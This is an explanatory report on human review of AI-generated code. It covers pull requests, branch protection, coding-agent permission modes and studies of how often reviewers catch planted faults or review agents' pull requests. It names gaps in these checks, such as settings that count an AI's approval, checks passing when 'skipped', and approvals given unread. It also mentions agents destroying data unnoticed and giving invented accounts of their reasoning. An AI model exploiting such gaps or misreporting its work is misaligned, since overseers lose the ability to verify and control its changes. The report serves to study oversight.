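# Human Review of AI-Generated Code Before Acceptance

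## How AI-written code enters a shared codebase

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program. Most software teams do this before merging the change into their shared code, and they pair it with automated checks that build and test the program. The practice is decades older than AI that can write code, and many organisations now use it as their main safeguard for such code. Their developers may use AI if a person reviews the result and the checks pass. This safeguard matters because the volume of AI-written code is growing fast, and more than one in five code reviews on the hosting site GitHub already involve an AI agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

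### From prompt to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the checkout page to refuse expired discount codes. The shop keeps its program in a repository, which stores every file and the history of every edit. The developer describes the task to an AI system, which writes the new code on a branch, a separate line of development where edits affect nobody else. Each saved set of changes on the branch is called a commit.

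At this stage nothing has changed for the rest of the team. To bring the work in, the developer (or the AI system) opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on GitHub gathers a description, a discussion, the list of commits, the results of the checks and the diff in one place. Reviewers read the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. In this example, it might show twenty new lines in one file and three altered lines in another.

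A pull request normally triggers the pipeline checks, which are automated steps such as builds, tests and security scans. Meanwhile, a reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines and, if satisfied, approves the change. Merging then adds the change to the shared codebase. A person can merge it manually, or the team can set GitHub to merge it automatically once every requirement is met.

Customers notice nothing until the team deploys the new version to production, the live systems and data that users depend on. Some teams deploy each merge automatically within minutes, while others collect merges into a release that someone starts by hand. If the new checkout page also refuses valid codes, the team can revert the change, which removes the merged lines. Reverting repairs the code but does not bring back orders that customers abandoned in the meantime or restore data that the faulty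 version overwrote.

### Assistants, agents and the points of acceptance

Two kinds of AI tool can produce the change. A coding assistant suggests code in the developer's editor, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion, runs the tests and opens the pull request. A coding agent can write the code, run the tests and open the pull request itself. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes workflows in which a developer guides the AI step by step from those in which the agent plans, executes, tests and revises with minimal human intervention. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When told to make a codebase easier to read, Claude Code analyses the files, moves code into helper functions, saves the result and can then open a pull request and write its description. GitHub's agent, Copilot, also opens a pull request, pushes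 its changes and requests a review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). People may not see any of an agent's work until the diff is finished.

The boundary depends on settings as much as on products. Anthropic's Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In acceptEdits mode, it can create, change and delete files inside the working folder without asking, and the developer is expected to review the diff afterwards. In Plan mode, it explores the code and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves that plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. A developer can switch between these modes mid-session with a keystroke.

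When Anthropic first offered auto mode, Claude Code by default requested approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a diff alone whether a developer approved each command in the session that produced it or nobody approved any.

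A person may accept something at four separate points on the way to production:

| Point | What the person accepts | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion in the editor | A few lines of code | Nothing outside the editor |
| Agent's command | One operation, before it runs | Whatever the agent did earlier in the session |
| Pull request | The whole diff | The agent's commands have run, and usually the pipeline checks too |
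| Deployment | The release of merged code to production | The change is part of the shared codebase |

The decision on a command is an action approval, because it comes before the operation and can prevent it. The decision on a pull request is an artefact review, because the reviewer examines a product of the work after the work is done. If the agent deleted a test database while fixing the discount codes, the reviewer could have prevented this only by rejecting the command, and the diff may not show the deletion.

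People also treat these decisions differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Carelessness may explain part of the gap, but most of the prompts probably concern harmless routine commands. The gap is still a reason not to treat one kind of acceptance as evidence of another.

On GitHub, pipeline checks do not start by default when Copilot pushes its work, because they run code from the change, sometimes with access to passwords and other secrets. Someone must first inspect the changes and click "Approve and run workflows", as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* instructs. This click only allows the checks to run, though it is easy to mistake for approval to merge. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step with a setting that starts the checks immediately, which GitHub announced in *Optionally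 skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

### What branch protection enforces

Branch protection lets a team require code review before a merge instead of relying on its members' habits. It is a group of GitHub repository settings that block a merge until every chosen requirement is met. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main settings. An administrator can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission, or an approval from the designated owner of the affected code. The administrator can also name checks that must pass.

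The rules also govern whose approval counts. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*. When Copilot is the author, the developer who gave it the task could otherwise approve the result without checking it. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count that developer's approval towards the total, and another reviewer has to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, that counts an approval from Copilot's reviewing function towards the required total, so a pull request in a repository that uses it can be approved without a human reviewer.

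Even when the reviewer is human, an auditor can establish from GitHub's record which account approved which version of the code, but not whether the account's owner read it. The reviewer chooses between "Comment", "Approve" and "Request changes", and GitHub stores the state of the diff at the moment of approval. The entry is the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the discount-code change or approved it unread. GitHub does offer a "Viewed" box beside each file, but reviewers tick it themselves to track their progress, and branch protection cannot require it.

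Better evidence is technically possible. Google's internal review tool logs when a developer opens it, views a diff, comments or approves. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) used those logs to estimate that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing changes. Such logs can show that someone approved a change without opening the diff, but not whether a reviewer who did open it understood the code or just scrolled through it.

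Several settings also weaken the guarantee in ways that a green tick does not show. By default, GitHub does not apply the restrictions to administrators. A required check satisfies the rule if its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". Anyone with write permission can set a check's status, unless an administrator has tied that check to a particular app. If the option to dismiss old approvals is off, an author can obtain an approval, push further commits and merge code that the approver never saw. GitHub recommends turning it on for teams concerned about this, and offers a milder alternative, under which someone other than the person who last pushed must approve the latest version.

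### From inspection meetings to light review

The formal history of code review begins at IBM with Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, published in 1976. Fagan's inspection took about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. It had five steps: an overview, individual preparation, the inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. In the meeting, one participant paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The only aim was to find errors, and the moderator stopped any attempt to design a solution. Sessions lasted no more than two hours because teams became worse at detecting errors after that. Fagan suggested a rate of 150 lines an hour, so a full session covered about 300 lines.

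Inspections of a 4,439-statement COBOL program at the insurer Aetna found 82% of all the errors eventually discovered, including those found in testing and six months of use. This was one small program by two programmers, and Fagan warned that IBM's own figures could not represent every situation. Inspections also required someone to go through the code and produced a written report from the moderator listing what the team had found, which matters as much for reviewing AI-generated code as the detection rate.

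One complete inspection of systems software took about 90 to 100 people-hours, and researchers came to doubt that the meeting was worth its share of that time. Fagan had held that reviewers found far fewer errors during preparation than in the meeting. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, recount that Lawrence Votta later found the reverse, with most defects coming from individual preparation, and that Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without meetings. Open-source projects such as Linux could not gather their contributors in a room, so they reviewed code by email, each reader in their own time. Web tools then gave the exchange more structure. Google had one in 2006, and GitHub, launched in 2008, popularised the pull request. As automated checks spread, many teams ran them before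 human review so that reviewers could think about design instead of build failures.

Code review at Google was light. In about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, Sadowski and colleagues found medians of 24 modified lines, one reviewer, and under four hours for the whole review. For most changes, the reviewer wrote nothing beyond the approval to commit. This does not necessarily mean the reviews were poor, since small changes are easier to review well.

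The purposes of review widened over the same period. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the most common first reason for reviewing, at 44%, closely followed by improving the code in other ways, such as readability. Respondents also wanted to share knowledge, keep the team aware of changes and have more than one person familiar with each part of the program. But among 570 review comments, 29% concerned code improvements and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it missed remarks that the author fixed without replying. Google, by contrast, introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, an early employee told Sadowski and colleagues.

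AI affects some of these purposes more than others. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 50% considered review less valuable than before for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Responsibility has become a more prominent purpose of review. Newman and colleagues note that the Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, partly so that a human is responsible for it.

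An approval given without reading the change can serve only to assign responsibility. It catches no defects and teaches nobody anything, but it puts the approver's name on the change, so the organisation knows whom to ask. When the discount-code change reaches production marked "reviewed" and "checks passed", those labels establish only that an authorised account approved some version of the diff and that the required checks did not report failure.

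## What a reviewer can and cannot tell from a code change

Suppose the reviewer of the discount-code change does read every line. The reviewer works from the diff, the pull request description, the test results, and any prior knowledge of the shop's software. The reviewer works out what the change should do, compares the code with that purpose, and looks for familiar kinds of mistake, then writes comments and decides whether to approve the change. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, split the same work into four stages: orientation, inspection, discussion, and the decision to merge.

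A reviewer who misunderstands the purpose of a change compares the code with the wrong thing and may approve it in good conscience. Most of the problems that developers fix during review concern how easily they can change the code later, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes that came out of reviews altered what the program did. Bacchelli and Bird found a similar figure at Microsoft, where 14% of comments were about defects.

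### Where the answer lies

Some faults are visible in the diff and others are not, so it helps to sort them by where a reviewer would have to look.

| Where the answer lies | Examples | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the diff | A hard-coded password; an obsolete way of scrambling passwords | Attention, and knowledge of the fault |
| Elsewhere in the codebase | A missing permission check; a function that duplicates an existing one | A search of code that the diff does not display, or long familiarity with it |
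| Outside the code | Behaviour under heavy load; whether the requirement was right | A measurement, or an answer from someone who knows the business |

A missing permission check is hard to see in a diff because nothing marks a line that someone forgot to write. Suppose a change adds a page that lists a customer's past orders. The diff looks the same whether the page needs its own check that the orders belong to the person asking for them, as every similar page has, or is already safe because a shared component does the check for all pages.

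Reading code gives at most hints of faults that lie outside it. A reviewer may notice a database query inside a loop and suspect that it will be slow, but how slow depends on the amount of data, the hardware and the traffic. Judging whether the requirement was right takes knowledge of the business. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments that planted faults of this kind in Python functions to test AI reviewers. One function calculates part of a year's insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year, where the convention calls for the actual number of days. Another sends an aircraft for maintenance only when both its hours and its cycles exceed their limits, although either should be enough. A programmer who does not know these conventions could read both functions carefully and find nothing wrong, while an insurance specialist might spot the premium error immediately.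 Which row of the table a fault belongs in therefore depends partly on what the reviewer knows.

### A plausible change that is wrong

Suppose a coding agent writes the discount-code change, and the heart of the diff is this:

```python
if code.expires_at < now():
    refuse("This discount code has expired.")
```

According to its description, a code change makes the checkout reject expired codes and includes new tests. The tests try one code that expired last week and one that expires next week, and the checkout handles both correctly. The reviewer sees a clear name, a sensible comparison and a polite message, and approves the change.

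The problem comes from a file that the change does not touch. Marketing staff enter expiry dates in a form, which saves "31 December" as midnight at the start of 31 December. The shop promises customers by email that the code works until the end of that day, so the new checkout rejects valid codes throughout their last day. The shopping basket page already handles this by calling an older function, `is_still_valid`, which adds a day before comparing the dates. The agent has therefore also written a second, conflicting version of an existing rule.

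A reviewer could find both faults by searching the repository for other uses of `expires_at`, which would take a minute or two. But nothing in the diff suggests the search, the tests are based on the agent's mistaken assumption, and a reviewer with eight more pull requests waiting has little reason to doubt two lines that look so ordinary. Even after a search, someone at the shop would have to decide whether to refuse a customer who filled a basket at five to midnight and paid at five past, because the code can't settle that.

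### How many reviewers find a planted fault

The discount-code fault is hard to spot because it lies outside the diff. Faults inside the diff should be easy to spot, and researchers have measured this by planting a known fault in a change and counting how many reviewers report it.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines online. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The instructions did not mention security. For 80 reviewers, the code built a database query directly from user input. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into an input field and the program runs it. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. The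 diff contained everything a reviewer needed to find either flaw.

About two thirds found the SQL injection and about a fifth found the unchecked number. Both flaws come from failing to check input, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they reviewed.

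Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested what happens when reviewers know from the start that security matters. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Asking participants to look for security problems made a very large difference.

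| Planted fault | Instruction | Reviewers who found it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None | 52 of 80 (65%) | Braz and colleagues, 2021 |
| Unchecked number | None | 14 of 66 (21%) | Braz and colleagues, 2021 |
| Ordinary logic bug in a rare case | None | 76 of 146 (52%) | Braz and colleagues, 2021 |
| Password in the error log | None | 1 of 33 (3%) | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |
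| Password in the error log | Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |
| MD5 | None | 7 of 33 (21%) | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |
| MD5 | Look for security issues | 25 of 41 (61%) | Braz and colleagues, 2022 |

The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. Others said they had focused on structure and readability, or had assumed that a separate security assessment would follow. Two more groups received a checklist along with the security instruction, but neither the general 22-item list nor a seven-item list that the researchers tailored to this change improved detection significantly. Most of the improvement therefore came from the one-sentence instruction, and about half of the reviewers who received it still missed the logged password.

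These rates would probably not be exactly the same for a working team. The participants were volunteers reading a stranger's code, with no customers to harm and no colleague to consult. But the researchers asked them to take the task seriously, and the changes were short. The rates also cannot be compared with Fagan's 82%, which was the share of errors found by a whole team.

Adding reviewers helps only to a limited extent. If each reviewer had a 21% chance of finding the unchecked number, independently of the others, at least one of two reviewers would find it 38% of the time, and at least one of four would find it 61% of the time. Reviewers who share a blind spot would do worse, and participants' explanations suggest that many do share one.

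*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is the closest equivalent for AI-written material. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the full program, since assertions are much shorter. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, alongside the functions they described, and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

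One example from their paper shows how a reviewer could miss such an error even when it is all in one line. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The AI-written assertion compares every pair. To avoid comparing a number with itself, it skips pairs with equal values instead of pairs with the same position. It therefore rejects the correct answer for a list that contains only two 3s.

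The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models, and judging an assertion is a narrower task than reviewing a pull request. The study also did not include human-written assertions for comparison, so the result does not establish that AI-written errors are harder to spot. It does cast doubt on the idea that giving people less to review makes their judgement reliable.

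### What changes when the author is a model

A reviewer puzzled by a human author's code can ask the author about it. Asking "Why didn't you use `is_still_valid`?" might reveal that the author had never heard of it, which would expose the fault. Heander and colleagues argue that a reviewer cannot question a model about its intent in the same way, because any account it gives of its reasoning may be invented. Developers in their workshops complained that an agent sounds sure of its solution and then reverses completely when challenged. Asking can still be useful, since the answer may point to a file worth reading, but the reviewer has to check the answer as carefully as the code.

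The developer who gave the agent its task can explain what the change is for, but not necessarily why the code looks as it does. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. To check complicated logic, 71% would ask a human author for clarification, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. One respondent said that with AI-written code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

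Reviewers also learn over time that one colleague is careful with dates but careless with error messages, and they read that colleague's code accordingly. A model's mistakes don't follow a familiar pattern. It may get a difficult algorithm right and then, as participants told Heander and colleagues, use the wrong version of a software library, even when the instructions named the right one. The resulting code looks correct but fails or behaves unpredictably. Because the agent presents all its work with the same assurance, the reviewer has no indication of which parts need closer reading. Heander and colleagues call the missing ability trust calibration, which means matching review effort to the risk of each part. Without it, they argue, people resort to reading every line, which is slow and tiring when a change spans ten files.

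Models routinely supply comments and descriptions with their code, but a fluent, slightly wrong description can leave a reviewer worse off than no description. Kaufman and Murali attached different comments to the same assertions. Some comments were accurate, while others added a condition, left one out or did both. Overall, having a comment did not improve accuracy. People were less accurate with low-quality comments than with accurate ones. They were also more confident with low-quality comments than with no comment, averaging 4.25 out of five compared with 3.99.

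### Do reviewers trust AI-written code too readily?

Survey figures are weak evidence that polished code misleads reviewers into accepting it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that only 25% of 116 respondents thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, but programmers can run code without merging it. It also reports that 99% had at least once accepted such code and later discovered a subtle bug, but almost any programmer who accepts enough code from any source will eventually accept a bug. The split by experience is more informative. Only about one in ten respondents with up to seven years' experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

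Developers' stated attitudes show the opposite pattern. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that 46% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey distrusted the output of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 65% gave AI-written pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones, and 11% gave them a higher one.

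People may say they are wary and then behave otherwise. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) examines real pull requests for signs of this. The study first measured duplication. Its method turns each function into a list of numbers that represents what the function does, so two functions with the same purpose get similar numbers even if their wording differs. It then compares every new function in a pull request with every existing function in the codebase and keeps the highest similarity score, so one badly duplicated function is enough to give the whole pull request a high score. Across 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

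Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over human reviewers' comments on a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Comments on the agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers infer that code that looks plausible may make reviewers less vigilant, so that duplication builds up unnoticed.

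The duplication finding is useful, but it comes from a single repository and relies on a similarity score; nobody confirmed that the functions were true duplicates. The inference about vigilance is much weaker. Huang and colleagues did not count how often reviewers pointed out duplicated code, or whether they approved it. A calm comment can still contain a serious objection, and people may see less point in getting angry at a machine. The classifier was also trained on general English, so it may have rated ordinary programming phrases such as "this kills the process" as more negative than a programmer would.

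Experiments that change only the label on the code give a cleaner test of whether reviewers act differently when they believe AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but scanned them in about the same detail. The researchers planted faults but did not count who found them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped reviewers find more.

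In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code under varying labels. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. Almost all of them used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the study did not find the penalty for AI use that earlier research had found. The paper does not report how many planted bugs the engineers caught, but some left no comments on code that contained them, and the researchers eventually had to make at least one comment compulsory.

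*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, examined wrong decisions in an experiment. It asked 385 developers to accept or reject small proposed revisions labelled as human or AI. Rahman and colleagues report that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

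The claim that reviewers relax when they know a model wrote the code has little support. If anything, labelling code as AI-generated makes some of them look at it longer. This evidence applies less to unlabelled code, because reviewers may not know that a model wrote it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code unaided. The better-supported concern is that people approve wrong code because they don't notice that it is wrong, whatever they feel about its author, so distrust alone does not solve the problem.

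### What evidence reviewers ask for

Rahman and colleagues asked what most often convinces a reviewer that a change is ready to approve. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour, while for AI-written changes it was the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41% | 24% |
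| Own reasoning through critical cases is enough to approve | 29% | 55% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Would approve and write down the uncertainty | 20% | 6% |
| Would pause the review because nobody clearly owns the change | 15% | 29% |

More respondents would run or inspect tests to check complicated logic in an AI-written change (65%) than in a human-written one (52%), and more would rewrite part of the logic themselves (21% against 11%). But they were less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve an AI-written change. That is sensible when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, as in the discount-code change, where the tests repeated the code's mistake.

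The survey records only what people say they do. It also put the human-written version of each question first, on the same page as the AI-written version, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Reviewers say they fall back on their own reasoning when they distrust the code, but in Kaufman and Murali's experiment this reasoning failed on about half of the wrong assertions, with no drop in confidence. Reasoning through the critical cases also works only if the reviewer knows which cases are critical. In the shop, the critical case was the last day of the offer, and only someone who knew about the marketing form would have thought of it.

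Respondents seem aware of this. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing project context or business rules, and 29% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong.

### A workflow for directing attention

Heander and colleagues tried to design a solution with reviewers. In collaboration with JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, they held a workshop in which 17 practitioners listed 64 challenges and voted on which groups were easy, annoying or dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch tools, and the researchers turned the sketches into a prototype with three levels.

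The overview level shows diagrams of the program's architecture and data flow, with a guided explanation of the change. The file level ranks files and lines by risk, partly by treating code that developers have rarely changed as riskier to change. It also shows warnings from a second AI system, the "judge", and limits on what the agent may do. The most detailed level divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests, and links each chunk to the relevant part of the prompt.

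In the discount-code example, the data-flow diagram might have helped a great deal if it had shown that `expires_at` comes from the marketing form and prompted the reviewer to look there. The risk ranking would probably not have helped, because it rates the files that a change touches, and this fault depends on a file that the change does not touch. The guided explanation might have done harm, because a model generates it and could repeat the false assumption in confident prose. Kaufman and Murali saw confidence rise in that situation. The judge is also a model, and Heander and colleagues accept that its verdicts are as opaque as the code, so they recommend using it only to direct attention.

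Nobody has yet reviewed code with this tool. The researchers showed survey respondents an animated demonstration, discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them, and analysed the remaining 43. On a five-point scale, the three levels scored between 3.5 and 3.9, with the chunks rated highest, and 63% of respondents expected the tool to reduce their effort. More than a third of respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops. These results show that developers want a tool like this, but the survey did not test whether it would help them find more faults.

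### Which limits are new

Most of these problems also occur in human-written code, so an organisation worried by them had reason to worry before it adopted AI. Human authors forget permission checks, duplicate functions, misunderstand requirements and write misleading descriptions. Participants in both experiments by Braz and colleagues missed flaws in code that people had written, before coding agents were in use. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents gave much the same technical reasons for pausing a review of human-written and AI-written changes. For example, 48% would pause over missing or weak tests in a human-written change, and 47% in an AI-written one.

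Knowing who wrote a change can both help and mislead a reviewer. When Rahman and colleagues asked what shapes reviewers' initial trust in a human-written change, 78% of respondents picked the author's track record, a cue that does not transfer neatly to a model. Butler and colleagues found that engineers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when the label said that a junior developer had written it. AI-written code can also come with a record of the instructions that produced it, which human-written code rarely has. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt when they had one, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

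AI-generated changes differ mainly in that no one may have thought the code through before it reaches the reviewer. Even a careless human author has to make some sense of code to write it. Careless human work also often looks careless, with clumsy names and a one-line description, whereas a model can produce a tidy change and a thorough description whether or not the logic is right. Unless the developer who prompted the agent studies the result before opening the pull request, the reviewer is the first person to try to understand it, although review is meant to be a second opinion. This may be why 34% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted AI-written changes to come with a statement that someone can explain and maintain them, twice the share who wanted this for human-written changes. Such a statement does not make the code correct, but it gives the reviewer someone to ask about the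 code.

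## How reviewers treat AI-written changes in practice

Experiments on code review measure what people find when they examine a change, but they can't show how often anyone examines AI-written changes in ordinary work. To study that, researchers use review activity recorded on GitHub and surveys of developers. Most pull requests by coding agents in popular projects have no recorded review, but human-written pull requests in the same projects get human attention about as rarely.

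### What GitHub's records contain

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 pull requests. Of the pull requests examined, 20,621 (61.38%) had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI reviewers alone handled 7,625 (58.77%), people alone handled 1,316 (10.14%), and both took part in 4,034 (31.09%).

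These figures do not show whether people neglect agents' pull requests more than other people's, so Duma and colleagues also compared the two within repositories that had both. The table restates their counts as shares of each group's pull requests.

| Recorded review | Agents, all popular repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
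| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared repositories, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 31% of those written by people (1,718 of 5,574). The 61% comes mostly from the other repositories, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of these repositories may have only one active developer, with nobody else to ask for a review, though Duma and colleagues did not check this.

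Reviews of agents' pull requests differ from reviews of human-written ones much more in form than in frequency. Review by people alone, without AI reviewers, was about three times as common on human-written pull requests as on agents'. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

The classification doesn't show that reviewers gave those instructions instead of evaluating the code. A comment counts as steering if it combines the name of an AI tool with a verb such as "fix" or "update". A reviewer could read the code closely, spot the discount-code fault and write "Copilot, fix this so codes work until midnight", and the comment would still count as steering. The category for ordinary human review includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), which don't show that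 the reviewer evaluated the code.

### Silence in the record

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. They acknowledge that a maintainer may have read the code without leaving a record. A developer can also read an agent's diff in the editor before opening the pull request, or go through it with a colleague on a call. Long before coding agents, reviewers at Google approved most changes without writing anything else. The count also includes pull requests that nobody merged, and a maintainer may close an unwanted one without commenting.

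Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev merged less than a minute after they opened. These pull requests had a median size of 68 changed lines. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, 68 lines would take 27 minutes to read, and someone reading ten times as fast would still need almost three minutes. So hardly anyone can have read a typical change of this kind between its opening and its merge, though they may have read it before the pull request opened.

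The share of instant merges was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex, 2.9% for Claude, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub's Copilot. These differences probably reflect where each tool first shows its work more than how careful its users are. Copilot's users first see the result in the pull request itself. If a tool shows the finished diff beforehand, developers could read every line and still merge the pull request instantly. An instant merge therefore doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code.

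A missing review record is weak evidence that nobody read the code. It matters more to an organisation that has promised human review, because without a record the organisation cannot show that the review took place.

### Why studies of the same data disagree

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, also used AIDev, with far starker results. They counted merged pull requests that had no comment or review from anyone except AI bots and the person who opened them. This was true of 79% of the pull requests that people had submitted with an agent's help, compared with 19.8% of purely human-written ones from the same repositories and period.

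The share of merged AI-assisted pull requests with no outside human response was highest, at 87% (11,817 of 13,618), for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. It was 61% for the established contributors who owned the most code. This is odd, because maintainers have the most reason to check the work of people they don't know. Gao and colleagues suspect that newcomers use agents for easy tasks. Some of the "newcomers" may also be existing team members, since the researchers identified newcomers from the names in each file's history and did not link different usernames belonging to one person. The newcomers' pull requests merged after about four hours on average, which would be quick for a stranger's work.

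In the same study, however, only 1.3% of pull requests that agents opened from their own bot accounts closed without a human response. Much of the gap between 1.3% and 79% may come from which account opened the pull request. When Copilot opens it, a comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as a human response. When the agent works through the developer's own account, the same comment doesn't count because it comes from the pull request's author.

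The two teams' results also differ for human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 69% of them, while Gao and colleagues found no outside human response to about 20% of those that merged. The teams used different samples and probably counted different kinds of comment, so neither figure can be taken as the rate at which people review code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines why findings in this literature conflict. Studies of AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents write larger changes than people, whether projects accept them more readily, and how much review they attract. The results depend on which agents and repositories each team included and which thresholds it set. The choice of agents alone can determine a finding. Codex supplied 21,799 of the 33,707 pull requests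 that Dao and colleagues analysed, and their figures imply that it accounted for about 98% of the instant merges. The instant-merge rate for the other agents combined was under 2%.

Agarwal and colleagues then ran into the same trouble with data of their own. They collected the pull request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026 and averaged the results across projects:

| Who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
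|---|---|---|
| No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that received independent human review depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is treated as a tool, the author is the person who invoked it, and 25.4% of agents' pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is treated as the author, the person who invoked it can count as an independent reviewer, and the agents' share rises to 65.5%.

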